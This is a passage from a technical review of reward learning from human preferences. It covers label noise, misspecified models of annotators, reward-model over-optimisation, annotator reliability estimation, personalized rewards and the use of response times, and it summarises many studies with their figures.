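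The alternative is to learn the biases from data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, trained a neural network to imitate how a person plans. They used 12 kinds of simulated people who moved around small grids. Some were short-sighted, overconfident or easily tempted, and half had added randomness. The researchers assumed that a person plans the same way on every grid. They also had to assume either that the person is close to optimal or that the true rewards are known for some grids.

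| What the learner assumes | Reward obtained, as a share of the maximum | Accuracy in predicting an optimal person's moves |
|---|---|---|
| People plan perfectly | 67.0% | 61.3% |
| People plan perfectly but choose with some noise | 79.7% | 59.8% |
| Same planner throughout, with rewards known for 7,000 of 8,000 grids | 89.5% | 62.0% |
| Same planner throughout, and close to optimal | 86.4% | 63.6% |
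| Same planner throughout, and nothing more | 2.6% | 72.4% |

The reward figures are averages over all 12 kinds of people. Learning the bias did better than assuming the wrong one. But the learner with the fewest assumptions inferred almost worthless rewards, even though it was the best at predicting an optimal person's moves. This is expected from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. A reward model's accuracy on new choices is therefore weak evidence that its rewards match what people value.

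Shah and colleagues were disappointed with the method overall, because a neural network is only an approximate planner. When the person planned perfectly, an exact planner obtained 98.1% of the maximum reward, while the network that had learned from known rewards obtained 86.9%. The exact planner still obtained at least 87.5% when people were biased but not random, but it could fall below 10% when they behaved randomly. On these grids, then, unmodelled noise reduced the reward more than the biases did.

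Comparisons where the designer already knows the better answer could do for annotators what grids with known rewards do. A designer could measure how much length or a confident tone misleads people on factual questions, then correct for the same effect on questions where the answer isn't known. The correction would be right only if people err in the same way on both. Shah and colleagues call their version of this assumption strong, since people probably have different biases in different tasks.

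## How much does the gap damage the learned reward and the trained system?

If a fifth of the labels in a dataset are wrong, a learner may still rank the options correctly, or it may become increasingly certain of a wrong ranking. This depends mainly on whether the errors cancel out.

### Random flips

Errors cancel out best when every label has the same chance f of being reversed. If 60% of annotators intend to choose A and f is 20%, A receives 56% of the labels, so its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 6. In general, reversals multiply the lead by 1 − 2f. Sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the designer needs about 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many labels to detect the smaller lead. When f is 20%, a lead of two standard errors requires 278 labels instead of 100.

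| Flip rate | Labels for A, if 60% intend A | Clean labels worth as much as 100,000 of these |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100,000 |
| 10% | 58% | 64,000 |
| 20% | 56% | 36,000 |
| 30% | 54% | 16,000 |
| 40% | 52% | 4,000 |
| 45% | 51% | 1,000 |

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, derive the same cost for a version of direct preference optimisation. In a simplified setting, the trained system falls short of the best possible one by at most an amount proportional to

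1/(1 − 2f) × √(d/n)

where d is the number of adjustable parameters and n the number of comparisons. Keeping this limit fixed as f rises requires 1/(1 − 2f)² times as many comparisons.

The guarantee applies only if training uses a corrected loss:

corrected loss = [(1 − f) × loss for the recorded label − f × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2f)

The corrected loss, averaged over the flips, equals the loss on clean labels. To use it, the designer has to know the flip rate f or find a value that works by trial and error. Ordinary training makes no correction, so flips shrink the learned reward gaps as lapses do, even with unlimited data.

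More data doesn't help if the errors consistently favor one option. Suppose again that 60% of annotators intend to choose A and 20% of labels are wrong, but that all the errors come from people who meant to choose A. A then receives only 40% of the labels, and increasing the number of labels from 100 to 100,000 would only make it look more certain that B is better. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk distinguish this kind of error from errors that don't favor one option in their work on annotator strain. They cite evidence from other kinds of machine learning that a larger dataset does not reliably stop a model from amplifying a bias.

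### Small errors in the model of the person

No annotator chooses exactly as the formula predicts, so it matters whether a small error in the formula causes only a small error in the learned reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) studied this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for demonstrations, where the learner infers the reward from the actions of a person performing a task. They measured the assumed model's error as its KL divergence from the person's real behaviour, which is zero when the model gives every action the right probability.

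Their first result is that a tiny error in the model of human choice can ruin the inference. Suppose a person can set a dial anywhere between 0 and 1. The learner sees a setting of 0.9 and infers that the person likes high settings. But people who like low settings might have a quirk that makes them a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a setting in a tiny range around 0.9. If that range is narrow enough, the quirk hardly changes their overall behaviour, so the model is still almost perfect. Yet 0.9 is now the most likely setting for someone who likes low ones, so the learner may have the preference backwards.

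Hong and colleagues prove that such a person could exist for any dataset, as long as actions vary continuously. The resulting error, measured as a squared distance, is more than half the largest possible. They consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to coincide exactly with the actions in the data. This problem also can't arise in the same form when annotators compare two options, because there are only two possible answers.

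Their second result is more encouraging. Under an assumption called strong log-concavity,

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

so halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the reward. To see what the assumption means, take any action and plot the logarithm of its probability against the strength of the person's preference. The curve must bend downwards everywhere, by at least a fixed amount c. Each action then points to one most likely preference, with no second peak far away. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla, and who should never switch to vanilla because the chocolate gets better.

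The assumption is stricter than this example suggests. It also fails for someone who lapses 10% of the time, even though they wouldn't switch to vanilla either. As the chocolate improves, their chance of picking vanilla levels off at 5% instead of continuing to fall, so the curve flattens. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies the assumption only if reward gaps are bounded. For a single comparison, the multiplier 2/c is about 300 with gaps of up to 5, compared with 8 for gaps close to zero. The result's guarantee is therefore much weaker when some options are far better than others.

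Hong and colleagues simulated people who were short-sighted or had false beliefs about their environment, and the error in the inferred reward grew smoothly with the error in the assumed model of those people. They also recorded ten real people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The inferred reward steadily improved as the researchers made the assumed model more like the real players. However, the learner only had to infer the position of the landing pad, which is much simpler than a reward for chatbot answers.

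### Why another analysis is more pessimistic

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, also study demonstrations but reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They object to measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because a reward function and its exact opposite are close together if both are small. Their measure is 0 when two reward functions rank all ways of behaving in the same order, and 1 when they are exact opposites.

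By this measure, a slightly wrong model can lead to an almost completely wrong reward whenever behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. For example, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that people will choose A over B 50.25% of the time if A is better by 0.01, and 49.75% of the time if B is better by 0.01. An error of half a percentage point is therefore enough to reverse the ranking. The measure ignores scale, so it counts this as a total failure, even though choosing the wrong option would leave the person only 0.01 worse off.

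Errors in the discount factor, which sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay, could be more serious. Suppose a person's factor is 0.99, but the learner assumes 0.98. The person shows no interest in entering a certain room. The learner could fit this behaviour with a reward of 980 for entering and a penalty of 1,000 for leaving on the next step, which cancel out at 0.98. At the person's real factor of 0.99, each visit has a net value of −10. Multiplying both amounts by 1,000 would fit the behaviour equally well but lower that value to −10,000.

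Skalse and Abate prove that even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor, or in the model of how actions change the environment, can cause such problems. An error of any size in the temperature is harmless by their measure. They take this result from their earlier paper, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which describes exactly which mistakes each standard model can tolerate.

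Hong and colleagues had shown earlier that the damage from a wrong discount factor is limited. Their result differs from Skalse and Abate's because Hong and colleagues assume that the data determine a single reward function, which excludes cases like the room. A learner that avoids very large rewards might also exclude such cases. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions could help, provided that the true one remains among them. Standard training on single chatbot answers doesn't use a discount factor, so this error doesn't arise there.

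### Known biases and overlooked options

A bias can make a person's values easier to infer if the learner knows about it. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, give the example of two drivers merging into traffic, one of whom prefers to go faster. If both plan well, they may make the same manoeuvre, and the learner then cannot tell which of them prefers speed. If both are short-sighted, the one who prefers speed may start to overtake while the other stays in lane.

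Chan and colleagues simulated several biases in small random environments. With enough data, a learner that modelled the bias correctly could infer the reward more accurately from a biased person than from a perfectly rational one, if the bias had the right strength. This was true of every bias except one in how people perceive gains and losses. But a learner that treated systematic biases as random noise could do worse than one that ignored the person's behaviour and kept its initial guess. A learner that knew the type of bias but not its exact strength did better than one that assumed noise.

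A learner can also be wrong about which options the person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging because they haven't noticed a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

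These errors are sometimes harmless on average. If the shopper would have bought the same packet anyway, a robot that overestimates what they saw draws conclusions that are sometimes too strong and sometimes too weak. Freedman and colleagues prove that the effects cancel out if overestimates and underestimates are equally likely. In their simulations, the typical mistake had little effect on the robot's behaviour. The worst results came when the person had overlooked the best option and the robot was unaware of some options the person had considered. The person's choice could then be the worst option the robot knew about, in which case the robot inferred the opposite of what they wanted.

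Annotators always have two answers to compare, but they can overlook part of one. If an annotator stops reading a long answer before reaching a serious mistake, the reward model learns from a choice between two answers that the annotator didn't fully compare.

### Corrupting a real dataset

In a separate experiment from the study of choice blindness, Wu swapped labels in the HH-RLHF dataset and trained two reward models on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma (2 billion). Wu trained each model several times at every level of corruption and tested it on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

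The reward margin is the average difference between a model's scores for the chosen and rejected answers. Wu estimates that DeBERTa's margin halved when 16% of labels were flipped, and Gemma's when 33% were. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, flipping 25% of labels halves a very small gap in scores, and flipping about 15% halves a gap of 3, so DeBERTa's result is unsurprising. Gemma kept more of its margin than a perfect fit to the flipped labels would have. Wu suggests that larger models may be more robust, though they might also learn subtler shortcuts that hide the damage.

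Accuracy fell much more slowly. The results for DeBERTa were:

| Labels swapped | Accuracy lost | Pairs ranked differently from the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, at random | 0.9 points | 11% |
| 30%, at random | 4.5 points | 20% |
| 50%, at random | 17.4 points | 44% |

With 10% of labels swapped, the model ranked 11% of pairs differently. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so accuracy barely changed. A designer who checked only accuracy would probably not notice these changes.

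Randomly flipping 30% of the labels also raised the correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.16 to 0.29. As the labels became less informative, the reward model relied more on length. Label errors that favour neither answer can therefore still bias a neural network trained on them.

### Why accuracy hides the damage

Accuracy records only which answer scores higher. If 80% of people prefer answer A, flipping 10% of labels reduces this to 74%. The learned reward gap falls from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still scores higher. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) reports the same pattern on four datasets, using reward models with up to 7 billion parameters. As the share of flipped labels rose, the models' predictions moved towards 50/50, but accuracy held up until that share reached 30 to 40%.

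The paper's own figures show that accuracy could suffer earlier. With 30% of labels flipped, most models kept over 90% of their best accuracy, but one of the larger models kept only 79% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF. If its best accuracy was 70%, it would have dropped to about 55%, not far above the 50% expected by chance.

Reward models seem robust to flipped labels partly because extra data improves their accuracy so little. Flipping 30% of labels is roughly like discarding 84% of the dataset, or halving it 2.6 times. In earlier work on summaries that Shen and colleagues cite, doubling the data raised accuracy by only 1.1 points. At that rate, flipping 10% of labels would lower accuracy by 0.7 points and flipping 30% would lower it by 2.9 points, which is not far from what Wu found on a different task.

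Test labels contain errors too, which makes any drop in accuracy look smaller. If 20% of test labels are wrong at random, a real drop of 1.5 points appears as 0.9 points.

Estimates of the noise already present in HH-RLHF vary widely. Wu puts it at 10 to 15%, based on 63% agreement between the researchers who built the dataset and its annotators. If both sides made independent errors at the same rate, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 24%. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. Some of what these estimates count as noise is probably sincere disagreement rather than error.

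Some results look contradictory because they define corruption differently. *Beyond Binary Preferences* replaced labels with random ones, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored 0.80 on a standard test with 25% random labels and 0.76 with 50%. But random labels act like lapses and match the original labels about half the time, so replacing 50% of labels flips only about 25%. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded models for answers that a program could check. It reports that some models still improved at mathematics and science with 70% of their rewards corrupted, while others did worse at 50%. Pairwise labels couldn't support learning in the same way with 70% of them flipped, because they contain no information at a flip rate of 50% and favour the wrong answer above it.

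### From the reward model to the trained system

Smaller reward gaps don't necessarily make a system worse, because the same answer can still have the highest score. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) shows theoretically that a given error in the reward does less harm when people clearly prefer the best answer to its rivals. Without such clear preferences, the paper's upper limit on the harm is proportional to the cube root of the squared error in the reward. As preferences become clearer, the limit approaches being proportional to the squared error. If the squared error falls to a thousandth, the first limit falls only to a tenth, while the second falls to a thousandth. Flipped labels reduce this benefit by making preferences look less clear. When a fifth of labels are flipped, a 95% preference looks like 77%.

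Wu tested the effect on a system's answers with best-of-N selection, in which a language model writes N answers and a reward model picks one. For each of 200 prompts, a corrupted reward model picked from up to 64 answers, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored its choice. With uncorrupted selection, this score rose by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and disappeared at 50%. Yet every corrupted model gave its own choices higher scores as N grew, so the designer would have seen steady improvement even when the selection was no better than random. Uniformly smaller rewards would not have changed the choices, so corruption must also have affected the ranking.

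The clean reward model is a poor substitute for true quality. It learned from the same imperfect dataset as the corrupted models, so the test can't detect faults they share, such as a bias towards longer answers. The test also favours the uncorrupted selector, which learned from the same labels as the clean reward model. No person judged the selected answers, and Wu did not train a language model on the corrupted rewards.

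Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained language models on noisy labels using direct preference optimisation. A large reward model served as the true judge, and they measured how often it preferred the trained system's answers to those of the system before training. Below a noise rate of 30%, each additional 10 percentage points of noise lowered this win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase lowered it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped a little at 45% noise but did harm at 50%.

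This acceleration is consistent with how flipped labels reduce the information in the data. Going from 0 to 10% noise removes 36% of the information, but going from 40 to 45% removes three quarters of what is left at 40%. Other studies find damage at lower noise rates. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025), adding 15% label noise lowered the true reward achieved by every training method tested. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found that direct preference optimisation deteriorated rapidly when the chance of a flip depended on the example.

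### When the errors fall on close comparisons

Wu also swapped 30% of labels, targeting either the clearest or the closest pairs. Swapping the clearest pairs left the reward signal largely intact, and DeBERTa's choices differed from the clean model's on 23% of test pairs, about the same as after random swaps. Swapping the closest pairs nearly destroyed the signal in both models and raised DeBERTa's rate to 40%. Wu argues that people are most likely to accept a swapped choice on close pairs, so ordinary experiments with random noise may understate the problem.

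Gao and colleagues, however, found no significant difference between random flips and noise concentrated on close pairs. Their simulated annotator followed the Bradley–Terry formula, so it made more mistakes on close pairs but still chose the better answer at least half the time. Wu reversed the label on every close pair, much as Li and colleagues did in one of their simulations. Wu's result is therefore better evidence about a bias that decides close cases than about people who find them difficult.

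Even so, the result is puzzling. If people split 52 to 48 between A and B, reversing every label changes A's share by only 4 points. If they split 95 to 5, it changes A's share by 90 points and teaches the model the opposite of a clear preference. Wu attributes the result to close pairs contributing most to what a reward model learns, but reversing a clear preference should also have a large effect. Both models showed the same pattern, so it probably isn't a fluke of training, but both used the same dataset.

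### Over-optimisation

A system trained on an imperfect reward often improves at first and then gets worse, even though its measured reward keeps rising. This is called over-optimisation. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) studied it by treating one reward model as the true judge and training others to imitate it. For best-of-N selection, the true reward gained was close to

d × (α − βd)

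where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the selected answers and the system's original ones, and α and β are constants fitted to the results. The gain peaks at d = α/2β and is gone at twice that distance. A stronger penalty for drifting from the original system did not improve the true reward at any given distance. Gao and colleagues likewise found that a stronger penalty did not protect against noisy labels.

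Random errors in the scores explain only part of this. Suppose the quality of 64 answers follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and each score contains a random error of the same size. The answer with the highest score will seem to be 3.3 above average but will really be only about 1.7 above, because the top-scoring answer tends to be one whose error raised its score. With perfect scores, the chosen answer would be 2.3 above average. Even with these errors, quality keeps rising as the system selects from more answers. Quality can fall when some answers score far higher than they deserve, which becomes more likely as the system moves away from the answers that annotators compared. A consistent bias, such as one towards agreement with the user, can have the same effect.

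*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the turning point must depend on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on. Noisy labels act like a smaller dataset, so the turning point should come earlier when labels are noisy.

*AlpacaFarm* (2023), an early test of noise, used language models to simulate annotators. Systems trained on real human labels got worse when optimisation went too far, but systems trained on the labels of a single GPT-4 annotator did not. The researchers reproduced the decline by using 13 simulated annotators and flipping 25% of their labels. The flips accounted for most of the effect. Flipping 35% also caused over-optimisation, but flipping 17.5% did not. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) also trained its reward models with 25% noise. Such experiments show that random errors can be enough to cause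 a decline, but the researchers chose the amount of noise partly because it produced one.

In *AlpacaFarm*, people then compared the trained systems' answers with those of OpenAI's Davinci003 model. The table also shows how often a single label from each source differed from the majority of three others.

| Source of the training labels | Labels that differed from the majority | Wins according to people |
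|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 35% | 55% |
| A single GPT-4 annotator | 10% | 50% |
| Simulated annotators with 25% flips | 43% | 43% |
| None (the system before this training) | – | 44% |

The consistency of the labels was a poor guide to how well the trained system would do. Training on the noisiest labels brought no improvement, but the human labels produced the best system despite being far less consistent than GPT-4's. The people who judged the answers probably shared preferences with the people who labelled the training data, including a liking for longer answers.

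## Can a richer model of the annotator close the gap?

Researchers have tried to correct the learned reward by including people's errors and differences in the formula that links values to choices. Every such method adds more to estimate, so it needs more data, a stronger assumption, or both.

### Assuming a flip rate

The smallest addition is a single number, ε, for the share of labels that record the opposite of the intended choice. If L is the Bradley–Terry probability of choosing A, then

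P(label favours A) = (1 − ε) × L + ε × (1 − L)

With unlimited data, the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues leads to the same rewards as this formula. Another common method, conservative DPO, uses label smoothing instead, with a weight of ε on the opposite answer. The two methods move the rewards in opposite directions. Suppose the true gap is 2 and 10% of labels are flipped:

| Assumed flip rate | Gap learned with the corrected loss | Gap learned with smoothing |
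|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 5% | 1.65 | 1.23 |
| 10% | 2.00 | 1.07 |
| 15% | 2.67 | 0.91 |
| 20% | No finite value | 0.77 |

Smoothing makes the shrinkage worse, while the corrected loss overestimates the gap if the assumed rate is too high, as happens with lapses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts most real annotation noise between 5% and 20%, a range too wide to help much in choosing the rate.

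Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, tested these methods on a small language model. They flipped some of the labels in 19,852 comparisons, trained the model, and used a separate reward model to compare its answers with those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the flips did no net harm.

| Training method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
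|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Corrected loss, given the true rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| Smoothing, given the true rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| A separate weight for each label | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Even with the exact flip rate, the corrected loss undid only part of the damage from the flips. *CompassDPO* (2026) found a similar result on a safety dataset, except that smoothing also slowed the decline there.

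Luo and colleagues' simulations help to explain why correcting for a single flip rate achieves so little. The corrected loss brought the overall size of the estimated preferences closer to the truth, but it didn't improve their direction, which determines how answers rank. When flips were random, the error in direction was 0.383 with or without the correction. When flips depended on a feature of the options, it was 0.592 with the correction and 0.591 without. On clean data, where the correction assumes flips that don't exist, it raised the total error from 0.162 to 0.445, measured relative to the size of the true preferences.

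### Doubting individual labels

*When Human Preferences Flip* lets the flip probability differ from one comparison to the next. Luo and colleagues point out that this method is reliable only if its model of when people err is correct. Their own method, in the last row of the table, makes no attempt to predict errors. It gives every label a weight w between 0 and 1:

P(recorded label) = w × p + (1 − w) × (1 − p)

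Here p is the probability the current model gives to the recorded choice. With a weight of 1, the learner uses the label as recorded; with ½, it ignores the label; and with 0, it reverses it. Because each label has its own weight, the learner could ignore or reverse any label that didn't fit the model, so a penalty keeps each weight at 1 unless the model strongly contradicts the label.

It is hard to tell from a single label whether it was flipped. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or genuine, even someone who knew the true rewards would misjudge it with probability 1 / (1 + e^gap), where gap is the difference in reward between the two options. That is 12% for a gap of 2 and 38% for a gap of 0.5. In the language model experiment, their method flagged about 30% of the flipped labels and 11 to 13% of the correct ones.

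The trained system nevertheless did better than one trained on clean labels, even when no labels had been flipped (52.8%). Some of the benefit must therefore come from something other than correcting flipped labels. The method may also discount labels that were doubtful to begin with.

A model that corrects for annotator error may also discount sincere labels. If 90% of annotators prefer casual answers, the labels of the other 10% look like errors under a model that has learned the majority's preference. Reversing those labels would record the minority as preferring casual answers too.

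### Scoring each annotator

If the dataset records who gave each label, the learner can estimate how reliable each person is. Dawid and Skene showed in 1979 how to do this when nobody knows the right answers. The algorithm starts with a guess at the answers, such as the majority vote. It scores each annotator by how often they match the guess, re-estimates the answers with more weight on the high scorers, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing much. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) applies this approach to preference labels. It estimates a table of error rates for each annotator, so it can represent someone who makes one kind of mistake more than another.

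Suppose two annotators are 95% and 60% reliable, and either answer is equally likely to be better. The first chooses A and the second chooses B. If A is better, the chance of seeing these two labels is 0.95 × 0.40. If B is better, it is 0.05 × 0.60. So

P(A is better) = 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03) ≈ 93%

A learner that trusts this figure will put the reward gap at about 2.5 in favour of A.

But the second annotator may have different tastes. Someone with firm views who shares the majority's preference on 60% of questions would get the same score as someone careless, because the score measures agreement with the consensus. In that case, one person wants A and the other wants B, so there is no single better answer for the 93% to refer to. If each represents half the users and feels equally strongly, the average gap is zero.

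Asking the second annotator the same questions again would help. Someone who chooses randomly, with a 60% chance of picking the better answer, would repeat their own choice only 52% of the time, while someone with firm tastes would nearly always repeat it. The consensus can also be wrong. If most annotators skim and pick the longer answer, a careful reader will get a poor score.

Reward learning more often uses a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each annotator j has their own consistency, β:

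P(j chooses A) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(A) − r(B)))

When the reward gap is 1, an annotator with a β of 2.94 is right 95% of the time, and one with a β of 0.41 is right 60% of the time. Unlike a fixed error rate, modeling annotators with β lets a weak annotator do better on easy pairs. With a gap of 4, the second annotator would be right 84% of the time.

Liu and colleagues argue in their survey of RLHF that one number per person is too crude, since the same annotator can be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others. Newer models let β vary with the type of question or the annotator's background, but each refinement leaves fewer labels for estimating each value. Even if the right answers were known, an estimate of 60% reliability would have a standard error of about 11 percentage points with 20 labels and about 5 with 100.

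*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for what annotators can judge. If people can't check a claim, their choice between a true answer and a false one shouldn't count as evidence that they don't care about truth. In a setting where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted reward models rewarded factual accuracy more than models trained with existing methods. The designer still needs a way to tell which questions each annotator can't judge. Discounting those labels also reduces the effect of a consistent bias without removing it. For example, people who can't judge accuracy may go by length or a confident tone instead.

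### Predicting a spread of scores

Distributional preference learning doesn't require information about who the annotators are. Siththaranjan and colleagues replace each answer's single score with a distribution of possible scores, to reflect how the answer's value changes with hidden context. One version gives each answer a mean and a spread and uses Thurstone's formula to model the choice between answers. The other divides the scale into fixed values and estimates the probability of each, so an answer's distribution can have two separate peaks.

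The method produces a measure of how much the text of the answers leaves unexplained:

r² = variance of the average scores / (variance of the average scores + average squared spread)

A value of 1 means that hidden context has no effect. On the HH-RLHF data, the version with an average and a spread gave 0.89 for helpfulness comparisons, 0.77 for harmlessness comparisons and 0.53 for the two combined. It therefore detected that annotators had followed two sets of instructions, although nothing in its input recorded this. The absolute values are hard to interpret, however, because the version with fixed values gave 0.53 for harmlessness alone, where annotators had only one set of instructions.

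Siththaranjan and colleagues then used the spread to make the system cautious. They judged each answer by the score it should fall below only 1% of the time.

| Reward model trained on the combined data | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Average and spread, judged by the average | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Average and spread, judged by the low score | 20.3% | 66.4% |
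| Fixed values, judged by the average | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Fixed values, judged by the low score | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Judged by their averages, both new models were worse than the standard one at rejecting harmful answers, so all of the improvement came from the caution.

Caution has a drawback when people legitimately disagree. In the college admissions example, a cautious system would leave out the Pell Grant information because most users find it slightly annoying, even though its average value is positive. The spread also doesn't distinguish answers that divide people from answers that confuse them, and comparisons alone don't determine its size from one prompt to the next.

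A related approach predicts what share of people would prefer each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to estimate this share, p, with a reward of 1 − (p − y)², where y is 1 or 0 depending on a single annotator's choice. On average, this reward is highest when the model reports the true share. With a fixed budget of 50,000 labels, labeling 50,000 pairs once each worked better than labeling 5,000 pairs ten times each. For one of the two models tested, the mean squared error was 0.076 with one label per pair and 0.097 with ten. However, the two conditions also used different training methods, and the "annotators" were a language model playing different characters.

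### Counting agreements instead of matching proportions

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) changes only the loss in the training process, to recover the average preference of a diverse population. It shows that standard training in effect gives more weight to people whose choices are less predictable. Someone who chooses at random has a choice variance of 0.25, while someone who picks the same answer 99% of the time has a variance of about 0.01.

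Their method looks for the rewards that maximise

sum over all comparisons of y × sign(r(A) − r(B))

where y is 1 if the person chose A and −1 if they chose B. This counts how often people chose the answer with the higher reward. It doesn't matter to this loss whether 55% or 95% of people choose A, as long as A scores higher. In the earlier example with three answers, where standard training ranked B first although 60% of people preferred A to B, the sign estimator would rank A first.

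The guarantee holds only if, for every answer, people's values are spread symmetrically around the average, so that a value any given amount above the average is as likely as one the same amount below. Suppose 70% of people value an option 1 unit more than the alternative and 30% value it 10 units less. On average, people value it 2.3 units less than the alternative, yet with Bradley–Terry noise they choose it 51% of the time. Aouad and colleagues use a case like this to show how standard training fails, but the sign estimator would fail too, because it follows the majority.

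*The Sign Estimator* tests its method on 200 simulated people, each a language model given a summary of a real person's answers to about 500 survey questions. The simulated people did not satisfy the symmetry assumption, but the estimator still reduced the error in the direction of the average preference from 63° to 41° and disagreement with the population's average ranking from about 12% to 8%. The 2026 version adds tests on real human feedback, where the method also predicted preferences more accurately than standard training.

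Discarding the proportions makes learning slower. The proven error bound shrinks with the cube root of the number of comparisons, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for an ordinary estimate whose model is correct. The loss is also flat almost everywhere, so it has no slope to guide training. In practice, Aouad and colleagues therefore replace the sign function with a smooth curve that they gradually make steeper.

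### A reward function for each person

As *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) points out, a shared reward model satisfies neither of two users with opposite tastes. Training a full reward model for each person would take far too many labels, so most methods share the work. They learn a small set of reward functions from everyone's choices and give each person, u, their own weights:

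reward for u = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + … + w_K × r_K

*LoRe* (2025) keeps the shared functions fixed when a new user arrives and uses the user's first few answers to set only the weights. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also chooses which questions to ask, picking the pairs where its current estimate is most uncertain. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) separates the preferences users share from those on which they differ.

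A few answers can't reveal much about an annotator's weights. Suppose there are eight shared functions, each question compares two answers that differ by 1 unit on one of them, and a typical weight is about 1. After ten answers, the standard error of each weight is at least 1.8. It falls to about 1 after 32 answers and 0.6 after 100. Well-chosen questions with bigger differences help, but after ten answers the result still depends heavily on what the method assumes about people in general.

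*Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) casts some doubt on whether personalization needs labelled comparisons from the target user. Its ranking model used none, yet it matched the best of the methods that share reward functions across users on all three datasets where the comparison was possible. Those methods couldn't be tested on the study's other benchmarks, which had no preference labels from which to fit a user's weights. The test measured how closely the chosen text overlapped with a reference text, which is a weak substitute for asking users what they prefer.

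Fitting separate weights to each annotator also preserves that annotator's mistakes. If someone tends to choose answers that agree with them, a reward function fitted to their choices will give higher scores to answers that agree with them.

### Response times

Choices reveal little about how strong a firm preference is, and response times might reveal more. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options until it reaches a threshold, b, on one side or the other. Evidence builds up at a rate v, the difference in value. The model predicts both the choice and the time:

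P(A chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−2bv)

average time = b × tanh(bv) / v

The first line is the Bradley–Terry model with a temperature that depends on b. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) also builds on this connection. With b at 1:

| Difference in value, v | Chance of choosing A | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 5 | 99.995% | 0.20 |

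It would take a lot of choices to distinguish the last two rows, but the times differ by more than a factor of two.

*Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) proves that response times can reveal the average preference of anonymous people who each answer only once, which choices alone can't do. The method scores each choice as 1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. With b at 1, an answer given after 0.2 units of time gets a weight of 4, while one given after 1 unit gets about 0.16. A small group with strong preferences can therefore outweigh a majority with weak ones. The method worked on simulated data and on a dataset of choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones.

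The proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold. A cautious person with a threshold of 2 and a v of 0.5 chooses A 88% of the time, as often as someone with a threshold of 1 and a v of 1, but takes four times as long. A careless click is a worse problem, because an answer given after 0.1 units gets a weight of 9. The method can adjust for time spent taking in the options, but with chatbot answers that time varies from pair to pair and could easily be much longer than the time spent deciding.

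*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes a weaker assumption. It compares response times only within a group of similar comparisons, such as those by the same annotator, and uses only their order. Within a group, it assumes that the faster a person answered a comparison, the larger the reward gap between the two options. With simulated response times, this method matched ordinary Bradley–Terry training with 61 to 83% as much data. The test on language models used agreement between annotators in place of response times, so it doesn't show that response times are informative when people compare chatbot answers. The study of Setswana tweets gives some reason for doubt, because speed was a poor guide to quality there.

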